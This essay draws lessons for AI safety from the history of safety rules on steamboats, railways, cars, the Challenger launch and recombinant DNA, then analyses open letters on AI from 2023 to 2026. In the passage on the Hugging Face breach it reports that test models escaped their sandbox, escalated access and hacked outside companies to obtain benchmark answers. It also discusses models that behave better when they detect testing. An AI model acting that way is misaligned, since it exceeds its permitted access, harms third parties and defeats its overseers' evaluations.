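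Steamboat owners opposed regulation, experts disagreed about why boilers burst, and members of Congress doubted that they had the power to interfere with private property, according to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002). In the 1830s the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate the explosions. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

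In April 1838 an explosion on the steamboat *Moselle* near Cincinnati killed 151 people, and a few months later the U.S. Congress passed its first safety law. The law barred anyone with an interest in making boilers from serving as an inspector, but it set no standards for inspections, and inspectors' only pay was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. A second law, in 1852, created a federal inspection service, made inspectors test each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure, and required a safety valve in a locked case.

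Many owners on the western rivers supported the second law. They wanted the government to license engineers and pay for inspections. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) suggests that licensing may have stopped owners from undercutting one another by hiring unqualified men. Owners also persuaded Congress to drop a rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. The engineers who ran the boats were less cooperative. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes their revolt against a patented safety device that the Treasury introduced under the law.

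Langlois and colleagues tested the usual account, in which the unregulated steamboat industry failed until the government stepped in. By about 1850, explosions on the western rivers per mile people travelled had already fallen by roughly four-fifths since the late 1820s, as builders improved their boilers and crews gained experience. Once they allowed for this long decline, they found that the law of 1838 had no detectable effect.

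The law of 1852 reduced steamboat boiler explosions. The published rates and mileage imply that 47 boilers exploded between 1853 and 1860, compared with about 131 if the earlier trend had continued. Explosions were 77% below that trend in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860, so part of the law's benefit was to bring forward a decline that would have happened anyway. Even this may overstate the law's effect, because a pump that kept running when the boat stopped had come into wide use just before the law passed.

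Mechanical engineers later wrote their own rules for boilers on land. *Engineering History*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory that killed 58 people and injured 117. The state then appointed a board to write boiler rules. In 1911 the society's president, Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company, proposed a national code. *Invention & Technology* reports that manufacturers, users and government agencies all helped write it.

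ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that some engineers and company officials called the boiler code too restrictive or too complicated, some boiler makers opposed limits on pressure, and several railroad managers wanted different inspection rules. ASME published the code in 1915, and most states eventually made it law. A single code would have appealed to manufacturers that sold boilers in many states. Insurers had been inspecting boilers since the 1860s, because they paid when one burst.

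### Railway brakes and couplers

American railroads of the 1880s came close to Alan Winfield's imaginary railway that moves fast and breaks things. A worker joined two freight cars by standing between them and guiding a link into place by hand as the cars came together. Employers could judge a man's experience by how many fingers he had lost. Brakemen stopped a train by running along the roofs of the moving cars and turning a brake wheel on each. In 1893, according to McDonald, one in nine trainmen was injured and one in 115 died.

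George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869 that let the driver stop the whole train from the locomotive. Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad* notes that he struggled at first to convince railroad officials that air could stop a train. Usselman's *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* explains that railroads adopted his brake quickly on passenger trains but much more gradually on freight trains. Freight cars travelled over many companies' lines, so a railroad that fitted brakes to its own cars gained little while they ran in trains with cars that had none. Railroads had the same problem with couplers, which had to match from car to car.

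Railroads mostly opposed safety laws because they cost money and were expected to reduce efficiency. Their opposition weakened because some railroad officials preferred a single federal rule to the conflicting ones several states had passed, and because better equipment promised higher profits. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, writes that railroads began to install the new brakes and couplers after 1888 because they raised productivity as well as safety. A train that can stop sooner can safely run faster and pull more weight.

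The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required all railroads in interstate trade to use automatic couplers and power brakes by 1898. The industry's own association chose the standard height for the couplers. Regulators then extended the deadline to August 1900 at the railroads' request, so the companies had seven years to comply with a law that many of them had reason to want.

| Year | Trainmen employed | Killed while coupling | Injured while coupling | Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
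|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.7 | 49 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.1 | 35 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.7 | 11 |

The death rate from coupling fell by 59% between 1893 and 1908, but 1893 was an unusually bad year. From 1894 to 1908, deaths fell by 38% and injuries by 68%.

Aldrich's figures show that between 1889 and 1901, deaths from coupling and braking fell from about 5.0 to 2.8 per thousand trainmen a year, while deaths from all other causes rose from about 3.5 to 4.5. Heavier traffic and faster trains may have been partly to blame for the rise. The railways illustrate Jason Crawford's view that safety is part of progress, but they also show that a company can give up some of its gain in safety to go faster.

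Aldrich credits the long decline in work accidents more to laws that made accidents expensive. Around 1900, families received compensation for only about half of the workers killed on the job, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. A federal law of 1908 raised the cost of a railroad worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Between 1911 and 1921, 44 states made employers compensate injured workers without a lawsuit. Large companies then hired safety engineers and put guards on their machines, and the death rate in steelmaking fell by two-thirds between 1910–13 and 1937–39. Small firms changed much less, because their insurance premiums hardly depended on how many accidents they had.

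### Ford's seat belts

The car industry had good evidence for seat belts by the mid-1950s. Researchers at Cornell University had found from crash studies that being thrown from a car more than doubled the risk of significant injury, though many drivers thought being thrown out would save them. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a report for the US road safety agency, describes how doctors' associations asked manufacturers to fit belts voluntarily. By November 1955 a delegate to the American Medical Association was proposing federal regulation instead.

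General Motors (GM) argued that seat belts might injure people and that customers didn't want them. Its safety engineer cited tests in which researchers used window-washers' belts to strap drugged dogs into a cage, then dropped the cage. The claim about customers had better support. The carmaker Nash had put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949, and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them.

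Ford took the opposite view and advertised its 1956 models as safer in a crash. It fitted stronger door latches and a steering wheel that absorbed some of the impact, and sold seat belts and padding as extras. Robert McNamara, the vice-president who championed the plan, warned colleagues that the government would step in if the industry did nothing. Ford began to drop the safety theme within months, after Chevrolet, GM's main brand, pulled ahead in sales.

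Many people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a note by The Henry Ford museum on one of the advertisements, also records that the campaign did not increase car sales. Ronan disputes that conclusion. Ford's sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. Ford told the press that one buyer in seven had ordered seat belts, though other company figures put the share at about 11%. By comparison, only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Demand for belts exceeded expectations by so much that Ford ran short of buckles.

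These figures are good evidence that the campaign didn't damage Ford, but weak evidence that it helped. Nearly nine in ten buyers still declined a cheap device that could save their lives. Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat led to 200,000 unnecessary deaths over the next decade. That is surely too high, because it relies on Ford's own forecast that belts would halve road deaths, and assumes that every car would have had them and everyone would have worn them.

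In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of putting style and power ahead of safety. GM hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologize to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. That September, Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for all new cars. Seat belts became compulsory equipment within two years, and some employees of AI labs now cite them as a precedent.

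According to National Safety Council figures that Langlois and colleagues reprint, deaths per mile driven fell by 8% between 1957 and 1967 and by 39% between 1967 and 1977. The law probably caused some of that difference, but a lower national speed limit also saved lives after 1974. As with steamboats, safety had already been improving for a long time, and the death rate fell by about two-thirds between the mid-1920s and 1957 without a federal standard.

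### Duty to the public and loyalty to the employer

Engineers argued on both sides of the seat belt dispute, and each side's view matched its employer's policy. The historian Edwin Layton made this kind of loyalty a central subject of *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971), a book about American engineers in the early twentieth century. The Society for the History of Technology's *Edwin T. Layton, Jr* credits the book with providing a general framework for understanding engineers and their institutional loyalties. Engineers saw themselves as independent professionals, like doctors, but most worked for a company or government department that could dismiss them.

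Layton's earlier article, *Frederick Haynes Newell and the Revolt of the Engineers*, follows one attempt to resolve the conflict. Newell, who had directed the federal government's irrigation works until it dismissed him in 1914, thought that a man stopped being a professional "the moment he takes orders from an employer". He wanted to unite engineers in one body that could speak for the public good. The leading societies stood in his way, because engineers who had become business executives largely controlled them.

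Newell took over a rival association that appealed to poorly paid younger engineers, and its membership grew from 2,300 to 20,000 between January 1919 and September 1920. The association then split into factions, inflation ended, and young engineers' pay improved. Within a few years only about 5,000 members remained.

In Layton's account, the rebels acted partly from conscience, but they also wanted better pay and more status, and many imagined a planned society in which engineers would do the planning. Newell proposed to study groups of people as machines. An accelerationist who suspects that AI safety experts want power for themselves could find some support in this history, although engineers who want influence can still be right about safety.

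Engineering societies changed their codes of ethics slowly. The American Society of Civil Engineers' first code, in 1914, covered only an engineer's conduct towards clients and other engineers (ASCE, 2007). The society didn't add a duty to "hold paramount" the safety of the public until 1976. Loyalty to a client may no longer conflict with that duty (ASCE, 2014). But a code can't protect an engineer from losing her job, and it gives her no authority to stop a project.

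### The launch of Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next day's launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. The engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber and let burning gas escape. They recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

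NASA's managers challenged the recommendation. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol engineer, later told the Presidential Commission investigating the accident that the data were not totally conclusive, but the forecast was far outside the company's experience. NASA asked Thiokol to reassess, and the company's managers conferred privately. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, the engineer Roger Boisjoly recalled cold stares from the managers when he pressed his case. One of them then told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol reversed its advice.

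*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board, including a schoolteacher. Millions of schoolchildren were able to watch live, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who approved the launch did not know that the engineers still opposed it, and would probably have waited if they had known all the facts.

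In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers had repeatedly accepted damage to the shuttle's O-rings, and she rejected the account of honest engineers and reckless managers. Hot gas had damaged the rings as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981, though the design allowed for no damage at all. Engineers studied each case, judged the risk acceptable and recommended flying again. The next time they found similar damage, it seemed normal because it was within their experience. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and it can lead people to accept a growing danger while following all of their organization's procedures.

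By this account, the engineers' failure to persuade NASA had begun years earlier, when they helped build the case that damaged seals were safe. On the night before the launch, they had only a few hours and incomplete data to overturn it. Boisjoly and his colleagues also felt that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas a contractor normally had to show that it was safe.

*Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If a flaw has a one in 25 chance of destroying each flight, there is still a 38% chance that the first 24 will all return. The 24 earlier successes were therefore poor evidence that the booster joint was sound.

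NASA didn't fly another shuttle for 32 months. It redesigned the joint, which caused no further losses in the remaining 110 flights. But in 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and the investigators found that NASA had again come to treat a known fault as normal.

### Recombinant DNA

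Molecular biologists restricted their own research before it had harmed anyone. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a method called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread, so he postponed the experiment.

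In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. Some objected that nobody could estimate the risks, and others feared that voluntary rules would become law. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the work to resume. On the last evening, lawyers warned the biologists that they and their universities could face ruinous lawsuits if an organism escaped and made people ill. According to many accounts, this warning helped win over the doubters, who voted the next morning.

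The biologists agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary good practice, riskier ones needed sealed cabinets or filtered air, and researchers would keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. They would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, and made compliance a condition of its grants.

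From 1978 the NIH relaxed the guidelines as experiments failed to reveal the feared dangers. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to this research. That doesn't show the precautions worked, because there may have been little danger to prevent. Watson later regretted supporting the moratorium, but it lasted only seven months, and the graded rules let most research continue while scientists learned more. By 1982 American patients could inject insulin made by engineered bacteria.

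Asilomar has had some influence on AI. Anthropic modeled the rising safety levels in its 2023 safety policy on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Carlsmith's preference for repeated safety tests over a single pause follows the same logic as those levels.

### What made the rules acceptable

| Case | Harm before the rule | Who set the rule | Effect on performance | What enforced it |
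|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | About 240 explosions on western rivers, 1825–1852 | Congress, with some owners' support | Little direct gain | Weak inspection from 1838, strict from 1852 |
| Factory boilers | Repeated explosions | Makers, users and officials | One standard for many markets | State laws and insurers |
| Railways | Thousands of coupling injuries a year | Congress, using some industry standards | Faster, heavier trains | Federal law, later backed by liability |
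| Cars | About 38,000 deaths a year | A federal agency | None for the driver | Federal law |
| Shuttle boosters | Damaged seals, no deaths | NASA and its contractor | Delayed launches | Internal procedures, which failed |
| Recombinant DNA | None | Biologists, then the NIH | Slower research at first | Grant conditions and fear of lawsuits |

Visible disasters moved lawmakers more than the overall level of danger did. Between 1848 and 1852, steamboat boiler explosions on the western rivers killed about 0.105 people per million person-miles. American cars had almost the same death rate per million vehicle-miles in the mid-1940s. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, and the steamboat figure leaves out fires and sinkings. Still, Congress had regulated boilers within months of the *Moselle* disaster, but it didn't regulate cars, which mostly killed one or two people at a time, until the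 mid-1960s.

Practitioners were more willing to accept rules they had helped write. The boiler code, the coupler standard and the Asilomar agreement all drew on the knowledge of people who would have to follow them. But an industry can use the same influence to prevent a rule. In the mid-1950s, when safety groups wanted a common standard for seat belts, the carmakers' association, which Ronan describes as dominated by GM, argued that a standard would be premature, and the project collapsed. Consumers Union then tested 39 belt brands and found that two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards.

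Engineers also accepted safety measures more readily when the safer design worked better. Railroads, for example, started buying air brakes before the law required them. The equivalent for AI would be an alignment method that makes a model more useful. But a seat belt does nothing for a driver who doesn't crash, and delaying a shuttle launch helps nobody if the shuttle would have survived. Such precautions require someone to accept a definite burden to avoid an uncertain harm. Most forms of restraint on AI do too, so companies are unlikely to adopt them out of convenience.

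In these cases, professional persuasion alone was rarely enough. The Franklin Institute's findings didn't make steamboats safe, the doctors' resolutions didn't get seat belts into cars, and Thiokol's engineers couldn't stop the Challenger launch. The biologists came closest to succeeding by persuasion, but lawyers had also warned them of lawsuits, and a funding agency could withhold their grants.

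The experts' work was still useful. The 1838 steamboat law did little because Congress hadn't told inspectors what to check, whereas the 1852 law required a pressure test that could find a weak boiler. When members of a profession persuade one another, they can provide the technical content of a law and weaken the opposition to it.

Famous cases may exaggerate the need for compulsion, because historians are less likely to study a profession that adopted a sensible precaution without a scandal or an act of Congress. They are also weak evidence of how often rules do harm. Regulation would look worse if the cases included the overcautious rules on nuclear power and vaccine trials that Grace describes.

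### Whether AI developers can learn from accidents

Most of these rules followed repeated accidents that society survived. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to write a better rule, so anyone who fears that outcome has to ask for restraint before the kind of accident that led earlier generations to accept rules.

The natural reply is that AI already produces smaller failures, such as the Hugging Face breach. Engineers can study such failures to find out why the models misbehaved, then change how they train and contain them. They also don't need to wait for accidents. The Franklin Institute learned why boilers burst by bursting them deliberately in a quarry, and AI developers can similarly try to provoke bad behaviour in a closed environment.

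This is a strong reply if the small failures have the same causes as the large one. The steam in a test boiler obeyed the same physics as the steam on a riverboat. But a capable AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. It may also have no opportunity to seize control of anything important until it is much more capable, so its earlier behaviour could be a poor guide to what it would do then. An engineer who expects each generation of models to resemble the last will find the reply more convincing than one who expects sudden changes.

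Engineers can also draw the wrong lesson from small failures. Shuttle engineers saw damaged seals for years and came to accept the damage because every crew had returned. An AI lab could likewise come to see breaches as more normal each time it contained one. To guard against this, engineers can decide in advance which failures will stop a project and who outside the company will hear about them. OpenAI set one such stopping rule when it pledged to pause at the "critical" risk tier.

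Learning also takes time. Fourteen years passed between the two steamboat laws, railroads took seven years to comply with the act of 1893, and a decade separated Ford's campaign from the federal law on car safety. AI companies release new models every few months. Even if every failure is survivable, a rule that takes seven years to take effect may apply to systems nobody uses anymore. This favors a flexible standard, such as the graded containment of the 1970s, which the NIH could tighten or relax without a new law.

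Asilomar is a precedent for acting before a disaster, but the biologists had advantages that AI developers lack. Few laboratories could do the work, many of them depended on the same public funder, and companies had hardly begun to invest. Frontier AI labs compete for huge revenues, and no single agency pays for their research. People who doubt that AI is dangerous can also point out that the biologists' fears proved exaggerated. That is a good reason not to treat every alarming theory as fact, but the biologists learned that the danger was small by doing the experiments under containment.

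An accident also tends to produce a rule against accidents of the same kind. The explosion of the *Moselle* led to boiler inspections, and injuries to workers coupling railroad cars led to better couplers. A breach like the one at Hugging Face may persuade engineers to build stronger test environments long before it persuades them to train new models more slowly.

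## Open letters on AI, 2023 to 2026, and who signed them

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand employees of AI companies called for tools that could slow automated AI research in a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Three earlier open letters about AI's dangers had far fewer signers from the frontier labs. Comparing the four gives some idea of which requests lab staff will sign, although each letter went to different people at a different time.

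### The three earlier letters

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI labs to stop training more capable systems for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't. It accused the labs of running an "out-of-control race" and objected to leaving decisions about AI development to "unelected tech leaders". It also quoted OpenAI's own statement that labs might one day need to limit the growth of computing power, and argued that they needed to do so now.

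The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause has 31,810 signatures, but very few came from the labs it addressed. In the first weeks, about seven researchers at DeepMind had signed, nobody at Anthropic and probably nobody at OpenAI. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a copy of the early names, includes DeepMind's Zachary Kenton and Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute. Early counts are unreliable because somebody shared the letter before its release and pranksters added false names. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting several experts and heads of non-profits. Everyone else first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

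Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023). At the end of May he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and calls for no specific action. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signers at its release, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The list later included 64 people at Google DeepMind, 29 at OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic.

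The Future of Life Institute published another open letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), on October 22, 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists signers as different as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Democratic presidents. The total has since passed 134,000. But according to the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), the signers included only six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind, four of OpenAI and none of Meta or xAI. Peng Zhang, of the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only chief executive of a leading lab to sign.

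| Letter | Request | Immediate or conditional | Who was to act | AI's benefits | Frontier lab staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Immediate | Labs, or governments if labs refused | A "flourishing future" and a long "AI summer" | About 7 in the first weeks |
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Neither | Nobody named | Not mentioned | 108 |
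| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence | Immediate, with conditions for lifting the ban | Nobody named | AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity" | 15 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Develop tools for pacing automated AI research | Tools now, a slowdown only if needed | The US government, with other countries | A "dramatically better future" | 1,134 at launch |

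Praise for AI's benefits doesn't explain how many people from the labs signed each letter. Three of the letters describe a better future with AI, but almost nobody from the labs signed two of them, while 108 people from the labs signed the only letter that leaves out the benefits.

The number of lab staff who signed each letter fits much better with how much the letter asked for. Few signed calls for a pause or a ban, but many signed a statement of concern and a request for tools. The two letters of 2023 make the best comparison, because AI changed little in the ten weeks between them. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the second but not the first. They evidently took the danger seriously enough to sign a statement containing the word "extinction", so something other than doubt about the danger must have kept them from signing in March. The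 obvious explanation is that the March letter asked for a pause, but a different organization also ran the second letter, and its single sentence gave people less to disagree with.

### The breach and the open-models letter

The Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can exploit flaws in software. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the models got out by finding an unknown flaw in a server that stores copies of downloaded files, then gaining higher levels of access until they reached a machine connected to the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test.

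Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and reported it to law enforcement. According to Nolan, OpenAI did not connect the intruders to its own test until days later. Axios reports that the models also broke into Modal Labs, another technology company. Altman described the incident as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training.

OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21. Microsoft led a letter defending open-weight models three days later, and 235 companies had signed it by August 2, according to Willison. The companies argued that closed models can also be hacked or misused, or "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They wrote that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, while open models let many researchers find and fix weaknesses. They also defended distillation, which means training one model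 on another's output. Anthropic replied three days after the letter, calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and warning that authoritarian governments could build stronger models than the United States.

The two July letters each appealed to values usually associated with the other side. In the open-weights letter, companies that wanted fewer limits appealed to safety, while in the pacing statement, employees who wanted a way to impose limits appealed to AI's promise. A technologist could find both persuasive, and OpenAI endorsed the pacing statement and later signed the open-weights letter.

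The letters conflict on one point, open-weight models. If an open-weight model reaches the frontier, anyone can download it and use it to speed up AI research, and no lab can recall it. Tools for pacing the whole frontier would therefore have to cover open models, which *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't mention.

### Who signed the 2026 statement

The launch-day list of *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signers: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from smaller companies. By August 2 the total had grown to 1,324. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was the one conspicuous absence. He also quotes AI researcher Andrew Trask's calculation of the share of each company's workforce that had signed by the first evening.

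| Company | Signers | Employees according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn is a poor source for these workforce figures. It misses employees without a profile and includes people who never updated theirs after leaving. If its numbers were off by up to 20%, the share of employees who signed would be between 8.2% and 12.3% at Anthropic and between 2.8% and 4.2% at OpenAI. Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, so the count may include mentions in the comments.

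The Google figure has a worse problem, because it compares signers from all over Google, including a security officer at its cloud business, with a headcount of only 10,219. Google employs far more people than that, so the number must be roughly the size of DeepMind. DeepMind's own share is therefore probably below 1.9%, and the share for Google as a whole is a small fraction of 1%.

Even with better workforce figures, the signatures wouldn't show how many employees agreed with the statement, because some who agreed may not have signed. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on senior people, who signed at a much higher rate than 4%. In November 2023, when OpenAI's survival seemed to be at stake, nearly all of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board bring Altman back.

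The number of signatories at OpenAI has also grown since 2023 only because the company became much larger. The 29 employees who signed the extinction statement were nearly 4% of a workforce of 770, slightly more than the 3.3% who signed on the first day in 2026. This comparison is unfair to the later statement, which asks for more and had been public for only a few hours.

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also had their employers' approval. OpenAI said the world might need to slow AI "at some point in the future", and Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the petition's wording. Anthropic supported the petition and noted that its chief executive had signed it. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond.

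Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest shares, perhaps because an endorsement made signing feel safe. Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, so its share would probably have been high anyway. The boiler code and Asilomar suggest that practitioners more readily accept rules they helped write. The 2026 statement fits that pattern. A lab worked on the text, and two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it. In March 2023, the labs received a finished letter that accused them of recklessness.

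### Reasons in the 70 comments

On launch day, 70 signers had added public comments, all in a personal capacity. The table sorts these comments by the reasons the signers gave. A comment counts under a reason only if the signer stated that reason outright, and it can count under several. The table includes speed because so many signers mentioned it.

| Reason | A comment counts if it | Comments |
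|---|---|---|
| Collective action | blames a race between companies or countries, or asks them to act together | 40 |
| Speed | warns that AI is outrunning people's ability to understand, govern or secure it, or asks for more time | 27 |
| Keeping an option open | wants a means of slowing AI to be ready in case people need it | 17 |
| Realizing benefits | says that AI could do great good | 12 |
| Security | names hacking, weapons or other misuse as a danger, or cites the breach | 8 |
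| Concentrated power | warns that AI or its regulation could give a few people, companies or governments too much power | 4 |
| None of these | | 10 |

Another reader would sort a few comments differently, so small gaps between the rows mean little. For example, a looser rule for concentrated power would add three people who objected to leaving decisions to a single company or country, bringing that row to seven. Collective action would still come first under any reasonable rule. Most of these signers didn't think their own company could solve the problem alone. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

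Some signers were unsure about slowing AI down but wanted to keep the option open. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to one that governments improvised in a crisis. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called pacing "heavy-handed" and thought the world might never need it. She wanted any limit to depend on measured risks, so that it wouldn't hold back harmless work.

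Others wanted much more than an option. Luke Bennett of Anthropic saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", and Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Grace Atwood, also of Anthropic, said that by slowing down she meant moving more research into safety, not doing less of it. Treating the 1,134 signatures as votes for a particular policy would misrepresent many of the signatories.

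The four signatories who feared concentrated power mostly worried that efforts to slow AI would contribute to it. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company, objected that many proposals for a pause would put AI in a few hands, but he signed because he wanted time to design a better one. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture and distrusted governments with such powerful technology. Accelerationists make the same arguments against restraint, but people who hold these values can still sign a request like this one.

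Only 12 comments mention AI's benefits, though the statement opens with them. Mentioning them may still have helped by removing an objection. A signer from OpenAI who posts as viemccoy called the statement the first letter of its kind that he found reasonable, because it asked the government to do something the labs couldn't do alone. He told his accelerationist followers that he, too, wanted to end death and disease, and promised to fight any permanent pause. He supported preparing for restraint but wrote that he wasn't in favour of stopping.

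These 70 commenters are only 6% of the signers, and they are probably more committed than those who just signed. Most of their comments also appeared beside their names and employers, where few people would mention a less flattering motive, such as following a boss who had signed.

### Critics who thought it went too far

*Pacing the Frontier* drew criticism at once. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* sorts the objections into three groups, the first of which is about China. The economist Christian Catalini asked why the Chinese would hold back just because American labs did.

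Catalini's objection is a good one against a slowdown by American labs alone, but the signers asked for an international effort because they expected nobody to slow down alone. Several of them shared his worry. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the greater danger. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, opposed any slowdown while competitors kept advancing. Michael Thiessen of Google was more hopeful, because China had indicated that it wanted to cooperate on safety. Catalini's question is still a serious one for whoever has to negotiate and verify an agreement, but it isn't a reason to avoid finding out whether verification is possible.

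Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had a simpler complaint about the labs: "They could just stop." The usual answer is that a lab that stops alone only gives up its place to a rival. Labs also can't freely agree to stop together, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned the antitrust problem.

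Sinofsky still has a point, because labs can take some precautions on their own. OpenAI paused some training after the breach without waiting for permission, and labs are free to spend more on alignment. John Schulman, who signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. A lab that asks for outside restraint is more credible if it has already taken the precautions it can manage alone.

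The third objection is that large companies want regulation to protect them from smaller ones. A slowdown at the frontier could protect the leaders by giving them longer to profit from their lead. But it would also fall hardest on the companies that train the largest models, and rivals behind the frontier could use the time to catch up. The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence. Axios reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits. A company that wanted rules as a barrier to small rivals would have less reason to fight audits. If Bores is right, OpenAI may endorse restraint in general but resist bills that would impose it.

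Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected on moral grounds. On the day his chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement, Zuckerberg described the rival labs' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He told the *New York Times* that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values".

The signers hadn't asked for tight control, and at least 62 of Zuckerberg's employees apparently saw no conflict between signing and their own values. Still, someone who thinks people should be free to build and share AI could reasonably dislike the idea of an international body that decides how fast research may go. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had a similar worry. He wrote that if rules covered only public models, the most advanced systems might move into private hands, where outsiders couldn't examine them.

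### Critics who thought it said too little

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had the opposite complaint. In a clause-by-clause reply that Mowshowitz reprints, he called the statement progress but accused it of playing down the danger. The opening line calls a better future "not guaranteed", which Soares considered a strange way to describe a disagreement between experts who put the chance of destroying civilization at 2 to 20% and others who put it above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately.

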